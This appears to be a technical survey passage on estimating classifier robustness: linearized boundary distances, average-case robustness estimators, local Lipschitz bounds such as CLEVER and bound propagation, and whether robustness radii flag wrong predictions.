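In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the linearization on 42 pretrained image encoders, networks that turn an image into an internal representation. They trained a linear classifier on top of each encoder. For every image that a model classified correctly, they took a step of length 0.25 directly against the margin's gradient, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and compared the actual drop in the margin with the predicted drop. The actual drop was larger in only 2,741 of 39,172 cases (7%), so the linearization usually overestimates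 how much a step in this direction reduces the margin.

Moving in other directions can produce a larger drop than moving along the original gradient. Huang and colleagues also ran a search that takes many small steps within the same radius and recomputes the gradient after each one. It often found a much larger drop than the single step did, and in a sample of 600 images most of the difference came from movement at right angles to the original gradient. For one encoder, ViT-B/16, 60.1% of the correct predictions stayed correct under a ten-step search, but only 8.4% did under a 200-step search. For another, DINO ViT-S/16, going from ten steps to 200 lowered the share by only 2 percentage points.

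The linearized distance did not predict which encoders would collapse this way. Across the 42 encoders, its median had a rank correlation of −0.02 with the loss between ten and 200 steps. A measure of how much the ten-step search improved on the single step had a correlation of 0.81. Among images that survived the ten-step search, a score combining this improvement with the remaining margin predicted which would fail the 200-step search, with an AUROC of 0.82. But both measures require the ten-step search, which starts from ten places and so takes about a hundred gradient computations per image, while the linearized distance needs one per rival class.

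Models trained for robustness behaved better. Huang and colleagues compared four of them with ordinary models of matching architecture. None of the four lost any predictions when the search grew from ten steps to 200, and their linearized distances were much longer, relative to the test radius, than those of the ordinary models.

A single distance also cannot show how much of the space around an input gets a different answer. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) measured the distance to the boundary in a series of directions, starting with the direction of the closest boundary point it found. The distance rose smoothly from one direction to the next, mostly over the first few. An attacker needs only the shortest distance, but an operator worried about sensor noise needs the average-case robustness, which is the probability that the predicted class stays the same when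 random noise of a stated size is added to the input.

### Counting each flip once

The simple way to measure average-case robustness is to add noise to many copies of the input, run the model on each and count how often the predicted class stays the same. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, needed about 10,000 copies per image for the result to stabilize, so they looked for a formula based on the margins and their gradients.

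Adding up the flip probabilities from the two-class formula over the rival classes can overstate the chance that the answer changes, because the same noise may push the input past two boundaries at once. Suppose two rivals each have a flip probability of 31%. If the gradients of both margins point in the same direction, any noise that crosses one boundary also crosses the other, and the total is 31%. If the gradients are perpendicular, the crossings are independent and the total is 52%. Adding gives the right total, 62%, only if the gradients point in opposite directions, because then no noise crosses both boundaries.

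For a linear model with C classes, Han and colleagues show that average-case robustness is exactly

P(Z₁ < z₁, …, Z_{C−1} < z_{C−1}), with zᵢ = mᵢ / (σ‖gᵢ‖).

Here mᵢ is the margin over rival i, gᵢ is its gradient, and zᵢ is the distance to that rival's boundary in units of the noise scale. The Zᵢ are standard normal variables, and the correlation between Zᵢ and Zⱼ is the cosine of the angle between gᵢ and gⱼ. Including these correlations avoids the double counting. They matter in practice because, as Han and colleagues found, the boundaries of real networks are far from perpendicular. One reason is that every margin contains the logit of the predicted class, so all the gradients share a term.

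This probability is given by the cumulative distribution function of a multivariate normal distribution. It has no simple closed form, so software estimates it by sampling. But for ten classes the samples have nine dimensions instead of an image's 3,072, and drawing them doesn't require running the network again.

Han and colleagues also give an approximation of average-case robustness that takes less computation, 1/(1 + Σ exp(−zᵢ)). The softmax probability of the predicted class, or confidence, is 1/(1 + Σ exp(−mᵢ)), the same expression without the division by σ‖gᵢ‖. Confidence therefore doesn't account for differences in how sensitive the margins are to noise. In their experiments, average-case robustness and confidence were only weakly related for an ordinary ResNet18 and mildly related for more robust versions.

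### The Taylor and smoothed estimators

Applying the linear formula to a real network requires a straight-line approximation, and Han and colleagues try two. The Taylor estimator uses the margins and gradients at the input itself. The smoothed estimator, which they call MMSE (minimum mean-squared error), averages the margins and gradients over a few noisy copies of the input. This approximates the line that best fits the model across the region the noise covers, whereas the Taylor line only has to match the model at the input.

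In the toy model at x₁ = 1, noise of scale 0.25 flips 24.7% of predictions. The Taylor estimator gives only 21.6% because it ignores the squared term, which lowers the margin on average. Averaging over many noisy copies reduces the margin in the formula from 1 to 0.875, which raises the estimate to 24.6%.

Han and colleagues bound the errors of both estimators for margins that are quadratic functions of a very high-dimensional input. The Taylor estimator's bound grows with the noise scale and with the ratio of the strongest curvature to the length of the gradient. The smoothed estimator's bound replaces the strongest curvature with the difference between the strongest and the average curvature, so it is zero if the margin curves equally in all directions. This is because high-dimensional noise has almost the same length every time, so equal curvature shifts the margin by an almost constant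 amount, which averaging includes in the estimate.

The published bounds are flawed for three or more classes because they multiply one term per rival class. A single flat boundary would make the Taylor bound zero, even if all the others were strongly curved. The terms should be added instead, because an error at any one boundary can change the total. This correction doesn't change the roles of noise and curvature.

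The experimental results are consistent with this. On a ResNet18 that classifies CIFAR-10 images, the smoothed estimator came closest to the 10,000-copy count, followed closely by the Taylor estimator. Both became less accurate as the noise grew, but they stayed accurate at higher noise levels in models trained with a penalty on large gradients, which also makes a model more nearly linear. The strongest penalty reduced test accuracy from 94% to 85%.

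### How much time the formula saves

Han and colleagues timed the estimators on 50 images with noise of scale 0.1. Their text quotes speed-ups of 35 and 17 times, which fit only the last column below:

| Method | Processor, one copy at a time | Graphics card, one copy at a time | Graphics card, in batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, 10,000 copies | 1 h 41 min | 19 min 56 s | 35 s |
| Counting, 100 copies | 59 s | 12 s | 1 s |
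| Taylor estimator | 8 s | 2 s | under 1 s |
| Smoothed estimator, 5 copies | 41 s | 6 s | 2 s |

The smoothed estimator settles after about five copies, so it is far faster than counting with 10,000. Counting with 100 copies is less precise, but the standard error of the flip rate is at most 5 percentage points, which is enough to tell the 2% input from the 31% input in the earlier example. On a graphics card that processes copies in batches, this count takes half as long as the smoothed estimator. It also needs no gradients and doesn't assume linearity. The smoothed estimator needs more computation as the number of classes grows, because its formula requires a gradient for every rival class.

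The formula is more attractive when flips are rare. If noise changes the prediction once in 100,000 trials, 10,000 copies will probably show no flips, but the formula still gives an estimate. That estimate may be poor because it depends on the linearization far from the input. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) instead fits a normal distribution to the results of a modest number of samples, but warns that this method's accuracy is also doubtful for extremely rare flips. It points to importance sampling, which draws more noise from the region where flips occur and then corrects for the oversampling. Engineers face the same choice when they estimate how often a system will fail. Their first-order reliability method also replaces a curved boundary with a flat one, and *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) combines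 importance sampling with a learned model of the boundary to avoid that method's limitations.

When a guarantee is required, researchers still estimate these probabilities by counting the network's answers on noisy copies of the input. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) does this, then replaces each estimate with a lower limit that holds with high confidence, because the raw estimate could overstate how far the input can change without changing the prediction. Neither the Taylor nor the smoothed estimator provides such a limit. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) also treats the network as a black box, but it bounds the average squared error over a whole data set, so it cannot rank individual inputs.

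### Vulnerable images and wrong predictions

Han and colleagues argue from one experiment that average-case robustness identifies vulnerable images better than softmax confidence does. From each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, they took the 25 images with the highest estimated robustness and the 25 with the lowest. They trained a small network on 90% of these 500 images to tell the two groups apart from the pixels alone, and it classified 92% of the remaining images correctly. When they formed the groups by softmax confidence instead, the same kind of network classified 58% correctly. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 74% and 55%.

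The result shows that robust and vulnerable images look different. The vulnerable ones tend to have dull colours and an object that blends into the background, while the robust ones are bright and high in contrast. But each small network was trained to reproduce the groups formed by one score, so the comparison measures how well those groups can be recovered from the pixels, not whether confidence can predict which images change label under noise. The CIFAR-10 test also used only 50 images, too few to distinguish 58% from guessing.

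The experiment also does not involve wrong predictions, which may be stable while correct ones are fragile. Han and colleagues report in their appendix that they expected average-case robustness to correlate with accuracy but did not find this in practice. They also found that robustness differs between classes, with frogs much more robust than aeroplanes. A monitor with one threshold for all classes would therefore flag aeroplanes more often, whether or not the model makes more mistakes on them.

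## Can a whole neighbourhood of an input be checked?

A derivative taken at one point can miss a steep drop nearby. Suppose a model with a single input x has the margin

g(x) = 1 − 20·max(0, x − 0.1).

The margin stays at 1 until x reaches 0.1, then falls by 20 per unit of x. At x = 0 the gradient is zero, so the linearized distance (the margin divided by the gradient's length) is infinite, but the class changes at x = 0.15. ReLU, the function max(0, z), is one of the most common components of neural networks, so a real network can easily have a flat region beside a steep one.

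To rule out such a drop, we need the margin's local Lipschitz constant L over the ball of points within some distance R of the input. L is the largest ratio of margin change to input change between any two points in the ball. If the margin is differentiable, L equals the length of the longest gradient in the ball.

### From the constant to a safe radius

If the input moves by δ and stays inside the ball, the margin changes by at most L‖δ‖. A margin that starts at m therefore remains positive as long as ‖δ‖ is below m/L. This gives

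safe radius = the smaller of m/L and R.

The cap at R is necessary because L applies only inside the ball. With several rival classes, each margin has its own constant and gives its own radius, and the guarantee extends only to the smallest of these. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, prove this for differentiable classifiers and extend it to ReLU networks. The guarantee is only that the answer stays the same, so it can also hold for a wrong answer.

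The safe radius depends on the choice of R. For the margin above, a ball of radius 0.1 around x = 0 contains only the flat part, so L is 0 and the safe radius is 0.1. A ball of radius 0.2 includes the drop, so L is 20 and the safe radius is only 0.05. Both answers are correct but pessimistic, since the true distance is 0.15. The two-input toy model from the earlier sections is smoother, so its safe radius is closer to the true distance. Within 0.2 of x₁ = 1, the longest gradient of its margin is 5.31, which gives a safe radius of 0.188, compared with a true distance of 0.195.

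Some methods bound the Lipschitz constant of all the logits together instead of the margin's. In their systematic review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) show that the margin's constant is at most √2 times that of the logits. Using this bound gives a safe but overly conservative radius. In the same ball of the toy model, the largest singular value of the logit Jacobian reaches 7.27, which gives a safe radius of 0.097, about half the radius obtained directly from the margin.

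Computing L exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every network. Researchers therefore estimate L from samples or calculate an upper bound.

### Why random samples fall short

The simplest estimate is the largest gradient norm among many random points in the ball. It never exceeds the true constant and is usually below it, so the resulting radius may be too large to be safe.

With one input this is a minor problem. A quarter of the interval from −0.2 to 0.2 lies beyond 0.1, so a few dozen samples will almost certainly include the steep part. But suppose the same margin depends on just one of a photograph's 3,072 numbers. A random point in a ball with that many dimensions almost always differs from the centre by only a little in any given dimension. The relevant number rises by more than 0.1 in less than one part in 10¹⁹⁰ of the ball's volume. Every sample would therefore have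 a gradient of zero, even though raising that number by 0.15 changes the class.

### CLEVER

Weng and colleagues try to correct the underestimate with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate floods larger than any on record. Their score, CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), takes these steps for one input and one rival class:

1. Draw 1,024 random points from a ball around the input. Weng and colleagues use a radius of 5.
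2. Compute the margin's gradient at each point and keep only the greatest length.
3. Repeat this 500 times, which gives 500 maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. This distribution has a finite upper end, and the fitted end is the estimate of L.
5. Divide the margin by this estimate, and cap the result at the radius of the ball.

The choice of distribution rests on a theorem about the maximum of many independent samples. If the maximum's distribution converges after suitable rescaling, the limit belongs to one of three families. Weng and colleagues choose the reverse Weibull family because the gradient's length has a finite maximum. For nearly all the images they tested, a standard statistical test found no significant mismatch between the fitted distribution and the sampled maxima. This gives only limited support for the estimate of L, because the test checks the fit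 where there are data and the estimate lies at or beyond the largest observation.

Weng and colleagues also compared the scores with attack distances. An attack searches for a small change to the input that produces a chosen wrong class, and the attack distance is the size of the change it finds. A CLEVER score above that distance is too high. They used 100 ImageNet photographs and three networks. When the target was the most likely wrong class, the average score for ResNet-50 was 0.134, compared with an average attack distance of 0.212. The score exceeded the attack distance for 1% of the images on ResNet-50, none on MobileNet and 15% on Inception-v3. With the least likely class as the target, the figures were 4%, 4% and 25%. Weng and colleagues note that the excess on Inception-v3 was fairly small. These percentages may miss some errors, because a score below the attack distance can still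 be above the size of the smallest change that produces the target class.

The procedure also needs a lot of computation, at 512,000 gradients for each rival class. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so covering every rival would take about half a billion gradients per image. Weng and colleagues tested three rival classes per ImageNet image.

### The staircase objection

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objects that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". As a counterexample, he takes an easily fooled network and rounds each input unit to one of 255 levels before the first layer. The rounding barely affects the predictions, so the network is as easy to fool as before. But the rounding function is flat except at its jumps, so every sampled gradient is zero and CLEVER scores the network as if it were constant and highly robust.

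A function with jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant, and CLEVER is only meant for functions that have one. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a short, steep ramp. The function then has a finite Lipschitz constant, and narrowing the ramps can make the chance of sampling a nonzero gradient as small as desired. He adds that similar failures can happen by accident, for example when a computer rounds a very small gradient to zero. A user cannot tell from a good CLEVER score whether the network is robust or the estimate has failed.

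Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) reply in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that the score is for designers who know how their network processes its input. Such a designer can work around the rounding step by keeping it when computing the network's outputs but treating it as leaving the input unchanged when calculating gradients. Weng and colleagues tested this on DenseNet-121, a 121-layer ImageNet network, by adding either coarse colour rounding or JPEG compression. For the most likely wrong class, the average score was 0.142 without either step, 0.102 with rounding and 0.115 with compression, so neither step made the network look more robust.

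This answers the staircase example, but not the more general objection. In the photograph example above, no step needs replacing, and the gradient calculation correctly returns zero at every sampled point. Weng and colleagues also argue that random sampling is likely to escape small flat regions, and a larger ball helps here. With a radius of 5, about 13% of the samples would land on the steep part, and the score would be a safe 0.05. But if the drop began at 1 instead of 0.1, samples from this larger ball would almost certainly miss it too, and the score would be 5 even though the class changes at 1.05.

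The reply also introduces a second-order score for networks with smooth activations. It uses the gradient's length b at the input itself and a limit a on how strongly the margin curves within the ball. Moving by a distance t then lowers the margin by at most bt + at²/2. Setting this equal to the margin m and solving for t gives

safe radius = (√(b² + 2am) − b)/a,

again capped at R. In the toy model, a is 4 everywhere. At x₁ = 1 the formula gives 0.183, slightly worse than the 0.188 from the longest gradient. At x₁ = 3 it gives 0.76, compared with at best 0.70 from the longest gradient and a true distance of 1.01. Real networks show the same mixed picture. On a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10 images, the second-order score was the larger of the two for 82% of images when the rival was the most likely wrong class, but for only 24% when it was a random class. Since the limit on curvature also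 comes from sampling, this score is an estimate too.

### Why multiplying the layers is loose

To get a guarantee, we need an upper bound on L. The oldest approach is to multiply together the largest singular value of each layer's weight matrix. A weight matrix cannot stretch a change in its input by more than a factor of its largest singular value, and ReLU cannot stretch a change at all, so the product is an upper bound for the whole network.

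The product of the layers' largest singular values is often far too high as a bound on the Lipschitz constant, and it is too high even for a function as simple as |x|. We can write |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), a network with two hidden neurons. The first layer has weights 1 and −1, and the second has weights 1 and 1. Each layer has a largest singular value of √2, so the product is 2. But |x| never changes faster than x, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1. The product counts the full change from both neurons at once, although at least one of them is always off.

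The excess multiplies with depth. Taking the absolute value ten times still gives |x|, with a constant of 1, but the product for the ten-fold network is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The product is also the same for every input, so it does not indicate whether a particular neighbourhood is flat or steep.

### Bounding every Jacobian in the ball

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, get a tighter guarantee by working out which neurons can switch on or off near the input. The Jacobian of a ReLU network with three layers is the product

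W₃ D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁,

where each W is a layer's weight matrix and each D is a diagonal matrix of switches. A switch is 1 if the neuron's input is positive and 0 if it is negative. At exactly zero, ReLU has a corner and no derivative. The Clarke Jacobian, a generalization for functions with corners, allows the switch to take any value from 0 to 1 there.

The method first calculates the range of every neuron's input over the whole ball. If the range is all positive, the switch is 1, and if it is all negative, the switch is 0. If the range includes zero, the switch is uncertain and could be anything from 0 to 1. For the margin at the start of this section, the neuron's input is x − 0.1. Within 0.05 of x = 0, this is always negative, so the margin must be flat. Within 0.2, it runs from −0.3 to 0.1, so the slope can be anything from −20 to 0, and the bound on its size is 20, which is exact. Adding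 3,071 irrelevant inputs would not change this result, because the method calculates the range instead of relying on a random point to land on the drop.

Next, the method works backwards from the output, one layer at a time, and computes limits on each entry of the Jacobian. The difficult case is an entry J that could be positive or negative and is multiplied by an uncertain switch. The product lies between 0 and J. Suppose J ranges from −1.5 to 1.5. An earlier method, RecurJac, uses only this range, so its upper limit on the product is 1.5 whatever J is. Shi and colleagues instead use a sloping line as the upper limit, which rises from 0 when J is −1.5 to 1.5 when J is 1.5. They prove that no other straight line gives a tighter limit. Keeping track of how the product depends on J prevents some of the slack from building up across layers.

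Finally, the method adds up the largest possible absolute values along each row of the Jacobian and takes the largest total. This total is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant when every input variable can change by up to the same amount. If time remains, the method can split an uncertain neuron into an "on" case and an "off" case, bound each case separately and keep the larger result. Repeating this for more neurons tightens the bound.

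On a small network with 16 inputs and 32 neurons per hidden layer, an exact solver found a constant of 12.13 in 16 seconds. Shi and colleagues' bound was 12.28 in 7 seconds, and the layer product was 24.31. With 128 neurons per layer, the exact solver had not finished after 1,000 seconds. On image networks, they report these averages over 100 test images, without splitting neurons:

| Network | Layer product | RecurJac's limits | Shi and colleagues | Their running time |
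|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, 3 fully connected layers | 3,257 | 1,091 | 688 | 5 s |
| MNIST digits, 4-layer convolutional | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,473 | 8 s |
| CIFAR-10, 6-layer convolutional | 365 million | 12.5 million | 1.05 million | 30 s |
| TinyImageNet, 6-layer convolutional | 87 million | 714,189 | 25,096 | 137 s |

About a minute of splitting reduced the first bound from 688 to 397, but it reduced the second only from 5,473 to 5,459.

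The larger bounds are valid but too high to be very useful. When all pixels can change by the same amount, the margin's constant can be up to twice that of the logits. With a margin of 10, the CIFAR-10 bound would therefore guarantee the prediction only against changes of about 0.000005 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about 800 times smaller than the smallest brightness step in an ordinary digital image. The TinyImageNet bound would guarantee it against changes of about a twentieth of a step. Nobody knows the true constants of these networks, so we cannot tell how much of each bound is overestimate and how much is real sensitivity.

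A warning score has to rank inputs correctly, and the bound can distort the ranking because it is looser for some inputs than for others. If it were a thousand times too high for every input, the ranking would not change. How loose it is depends on how many switches are uncertain around the input. A small guaranteed radius may therefore mean that the prediction is fragile, or only that the bound is loose there.

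The bounds are more useful on small networks for tabular data. Shi and colleagues trained a network to predict whether a person has a high income, then bounded its derivatives as one feature ranged over all its values in the data. For 98 of 100 test cases, they proved that longer weekly working hours always raise the predicted confidence in a high income. They could prove the same for age in 40 cases.

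### What size of model each method can handle

Newer work has made guaranteed bounds faster to compute, mostly for simple architectures. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) bounds the local constant of feedforward networks, which pass the input through one layer after another. Earlier methods of this type solved one large optimization problem for the whole network, and the computation required rose steeply with depth. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* solves a small problem for each layer and passes a summary matrix to the next, so the computation grows only in proportion to depth.

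They also use the input's neighbourhood to narrow the range of slopes each neuron can have. For example, a neuron with the smooth activation tanh can have any slope between 0 and 1, but if its input stays between 1.5 and 2.5 throughout the ball, its slope stays between 0.03 and 0.18. As the ball shrinks, their bound approaches the largest singular value of the Jacobian at its centre. A fast variant replaces the optimization with a formula, and they recommend starting with this variant when answers are needed immediately.

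CLEVER can handle larger networks because it needs only gradients. Its published tests include ImageNet networks such as ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, which are much larger than the six-layer networks in the table above. According to Luo and colleagues, sampling methods scale well and often give close estimates but provide no certificate, while exact methods need far more computation and suit only small networks.

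Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, are even harder to check. Their attention layers mix information between tokens, the pieces of the input, using weights that depend on the input. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, because its sensitivity can grow without limit as the inputs get larger. Every existing upper bound therefore applies only to inputs up to a stated size.

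Even these restricted bounds can be very large. Luo and colleagues review a bound for a single attention layer that holds for all inputs up to size r and grows roughly with r² and the square root of the number of tokens. For 1,000 tokens, an r of 10 and weight matrices that do not stretch their inputs, the bound is about 11,000. Multiplying such numbers over dozens of layers would leave no useful guarantee.

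So far, guarantees for existing language models cover only parts of each model. *BlockCert* (2025) certifies local bounds for selected sublayers of TinyLlama, a small language model. These sublayers process each token separately, without attention. The paper's result for the whole model requires assuming that the remaining blocks have suitable Lipschitz constants.

The alternative is to build a network whose constant is small from the start. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, combine orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of every change, with operations that never lengthen a change, so the constant of the whole network is at most 1, however many layers it has. They scaled this design to between one and two billion parameters on ImageNet. Certified robust accuracy is the share of images that a network classifies correctly with a guaranteed radius of a given size. At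 a radius of 1, the design improved this accuracy by up to 8% over earlier networks of this kind.

For such a network, the guarantee takes almost no extra computation, because the safe radius is the margin divided by √2. But developers have to choose this design before training, so they cannot use it to certify a model already in use. The radius also gives a monitor no new way to rank predictions, because every margin is divided by the same number.

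## Do sensitive inputs get worse predictions?

In most of the tests described below, wrong predictions were on average more sensitive than correct ones, or closer to a decision boundary. There were many exceptions, though, including some of the most confident errors.

### Which errors the Jacobian can account for

The metrologists' rule from the first section is a special case of first-order error propagation, which also covers input errors that are related to each other. Let S be the covariance matrix of the input. Its diagonal holds the variance of each input variable, and its other entries describe how the errors of two variables rise and fall together. If the model is nearly linear over the range of these errors, the covariance matrix of the output is approximately

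J S Jᵀ,

where Jᵀ is the transpose of J. If every variable has independent noise of variance ε, the diagonal of this matrix adds up to ε times the squared Frobenius norm, the formula that Novak and colleagues derive.

In the toy model at x₁ = 1, suppose both inputs have a standard deviation of 0.01. The margin then has a standard deviation of 0.051 if the input errors are independent, 0.06 if they are always equal, and 0.04 if they are always equal and opposite. The Jacobian is the same in all three cases, so a norm of J gives the uncertainty of the output only for one assumed kind of input error.

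Error propagation also leaves out a whole class of mistakes. If x is the undisturbed input and e is the disturbance, the total error is

f(x + e) − truth = [f(x + e) − f(x)] + [f(x) − truth].

The Jacobian predicts the first bracket. The second is the error the model makes even on a perfect input, and J S Jᵀ omits it, just as the metrologists' calculated uncertainty omits any systematic effect they haven't recognized. Sensitivity should therefore track errors well only where input noise causes most of them.

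A classifier's test photographs usually have no known disturbance, but geometry still gives a reason to expect errors near the learned boundary. Suppose this boundary runs parallel to the correct one at a distance of 0.1. The model misclassifies every input in the strip between them, all of which lie within 0.1 of the learned boundary. Inputs within 0.1 on the other side of the learned boundary are classified correctly. If inputs are equally common on both sides, a monitor that flags everything within 0.1 of the learned boundary raises one false alarm for every error it catches. Errors with other causes, such as an object absent from the training data, can lie at any distance from the boundary.

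### Sensitivity and loss at single images

Novak and colleagues tested the relationship on fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives input from all neurons in the previous layer. They used the image data sets MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For each data set, they picked five networks at random from those that classified the training images perfectly, or almost perfectly for CIFAR-100. They then plotted the Frobenius norm of the probability Jacobian against the loss for each of 1,000 random test images.

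The network misclassified most of the images with the highest Jacobian norms. But some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones. Networks trained with squared error instead of cross-entropy showed a similar pattern with more scatter.

The appendix to the paper explains the shape of these plots. Let p be the probability that the network gives to the true class, so that the cross-entropy loss is −ln p, and let n be the number of classes. Novak and colleagues assume that the gradient of every logit has about the same length, √M, at every input. The gradient of p then has a length roughly between

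√(nM/(n − 1)) · p(1 − p) and √(2M) · p(1 − p).

The derivation also drops the terms that depend on the angles between the logits' gradients, which amounts to treating those gradients as perpendicular.

As the loss grows from zero, p(1 − p) rises until p reaches 0.5, at a loss of 0.69, and then falls back towards zero. The table applies the same assumptions to the whole Jacobian, for a network that puts all the remaining probability on one other class:

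| Probability of the true class | Prediction | Loss | Norm, in units of √M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 0.01 | 0.020 |
| 0.6 | right | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| 0.4 | wrong | 0.92 | 0.48 |
| 0.0001 | wrong | 9.2 | 0.0002 |

The last row has by far the worst prediction, and its norm is a hundredth of the first row's. The middle rows have the same norm, although one prediction is right and the other is wrong.

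The loss does not determine the norm either. Suppose a ten-class network again gives the true class a probability of 0.0001 but spreads the rest evenly over the other nine. The loss is still 9.2, but the norm is 0.31, about 1,600 times as high as before. A high norm therefore indicates that the network has split its probability among classes, and such predictions are often wrong.

If the assumption about the gradients held exactly, the norm would depend only on the softmax probabilities, and an operator would learn nothing new by computing it. Novak and colleagues compared their bounds with measurements on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and found that the gradient of p followed the loss closely. They present this as support for the norm as a measure of generalization, but the better the formula fits, the less information the norm can add to the probabilities.

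They also mention that the norm of the logit Jacobian predicted test performance less well than that of the probability Jacobian. Forouzesh and colleagues found the opposite, but both groups compared whole networks rather than single predictions.

### The robustness radii of right and wrong predictions

The robustness radius does not contain the factor p(1 − p), because it is a distance between inputs. Liu, Chen and colleagues measured it for correctly classified, misclassified and adversarial images in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020). Their radius is the largest amount by which every pixel can change at once without altering the predicted class. They found it by binary search, using a verifier, which is a program that tries to prove that the class stays the same within a given distance.

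An exact verifier took 11 seconds per check on a network with only about 100 neurons, and each radius takes several checks. Liu and colleagues therefore switched to a faster verifier that can underestimate a radius but never overestimates it. On the small network, its radii were between 44% and 100% of the exact ones, except for some that came out as zero.

The table shows the average radii for two convolutional networks, with ten images in each group. FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, makes an adversarial image by taking a single step of fixed size, while Carlini–Wagner and HopSkipJump search for the smallest change that changes the model's prediction.

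| Images | MNIST network (98.6% accurate) | CIFAR-10 network (73.7% accurate) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified | 0.0175 | 0.0017 |
| Misclassified | 0.0064 | 0.0009 |
| FGSM, step of 0.1 | 0.0055 | 0.0017 |
| FGSM, step of 0.05 | 0.0032 | 0.0016 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.0021 | 0.0003 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.0011 | 0.0002 |

Liu and colleagues trained 34 networks. In every one, the correctly classified images had a larger average radius than the misclassified ones, usually about two to four times as large. CLEVER, the sampling estimate from the previous section, separated the two groups less clearly.

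Some adversarial images have very small radii because the attacks that produce them search for the smallest change that works and stop just past the boundary. An attack that takes a fixed step, such as FGSM, can overshoot, and on the CIFAR-10 network the FGSM images had about the same radius as correctly classified ones. An attacker who knew about the check could overshoot on purpose. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this but believe such images are hard to find if the network is accurate.

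To set a threshold, an operator decides what share of correct predictions the application can afford to reject and finds the matching radius on test images. Liu and colleagues report these rates for the MNIST network, based on 100 images of each kind:

| Reject if the radius is below | Correct predictions rejected | Wrong predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 0% | 49% |
| 0.008 | 2% | 66% |
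| 0.010 | 3% | 75% |
| 0.012 | 8% | 89% |
| 0.014 | 13% | 97% |
| 0.016 | 24% | 100% |

Once the operator has chosen a threshold, the verifier needs only one check per image, because it no longer has to find the radius. This network misclassifies about 138 of 10,000 images. A threshold of 0.010 would catch about 104 of these errors and reject about 296 correct predictions, so about a quarter of the rejected predictions would be wrong. The error rate among the accepted images would fall from 1.4% to about 0.4%.

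Liu and colleagues repeated the test with 100 random images of each kind and got similar rates. For the misclassified images, the repeat adds little independent evidence. Only about 138 of MNIST's 10,000 test images were misclassified, so any two samples of 100 must share at least 62 or so.

### Larger networks

The most accurate CIFAR-10 networks use types of layer that the verifiers of the time could not handle. *RAT* (Yan and Weng, 2025) estimates the radius from a single gradient, without the guarantee. One version searches along the sign of the gradient for the point where the class changes. The faster version uses the linearization instead of a search.

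On CIFAR-10, the radius detected errors better than confidence did. For a WideResNet with ordinary training, its AUROC was 0.926, compared with 0.898 for softmax confidence. Yan and Weng then trained the network with their own method, which pushes correctly classified training images away from the boundary and pulls misclassified ones towards it. This raised the AUROC to 0.959 for the radius and 0.937 for confidence. Catching 95% of the errors meant falsely rejecting 14% of the correct predictions with the radius and 34% with confidence, although the second figure varied greatly between runs.

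The quality of the radius estimate mattered little. With the same network, the linearized version had an AUROC of 0.957, compared with 0.965 for the best of the slower searches. The linearized version processed 825 images per second, while that search processed 9 and using confidence alone processed 952.

On ImageNet, softmax confidence did better than the radius, with an AUROC of 0.868 against 0.847 for a ResNet-50, even though the network had been trained to make the radius informative. Yan and Weng write that their method beats every other confidence score on all data sets, but on ImageNet this is true only of their training method combined with ordinary softmax confidence. The two data sets differ in image size, number of classes and accuracy, and the experiments do not show which of these caused the reversal.

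A more robust model does not necessarily have more informative radii. Adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial images, increased the median radius of a ResNet18 from 0.00089 to 0.0033 for correct predictions and from 0.00017 to 0.00049 for wrong ones. Because both groups moved away from the boundary, the AUROC stayed at about 0.83. However, the same kind of training raised the AUROC of the WideResNet on CIFAR-10 from 0.926 to 0.955.

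### Overconfidence near the boundary

Distance could also help identify where confidence is misleading. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 0.8. In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) used the Carlini–Wagner attack to estimate how far each test image was from the boundary. They sorted the images by distance into ten groups of equal size and compared confidence with accuracy in each group. Their networks correctly classified 91.4% of CIFAR-10 images, 79.2% of CIFAR-100 images and 77.7% of ImageNet images.

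Accuracy rose with distance from the boundary on all three data sets. Confidence rose too, but it exceeded accuracy in every group. The gap was generally widest for images near the boundary and almost disappeared for images far from it. ImageNet was a partial exception, because its group closest to the boundary was relatively well calibrated. Qin and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's larger training set may have reduced overfitting.

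Predictions near the boundary also depended more on chance. When Qin and colleagues trained each network five times from different starting weights, the predicted probabilities varied most between runs for the images that were easiest to attack. This is consistent with the boundary being slightly misplaced, since each training run puts it in a slightly different place.

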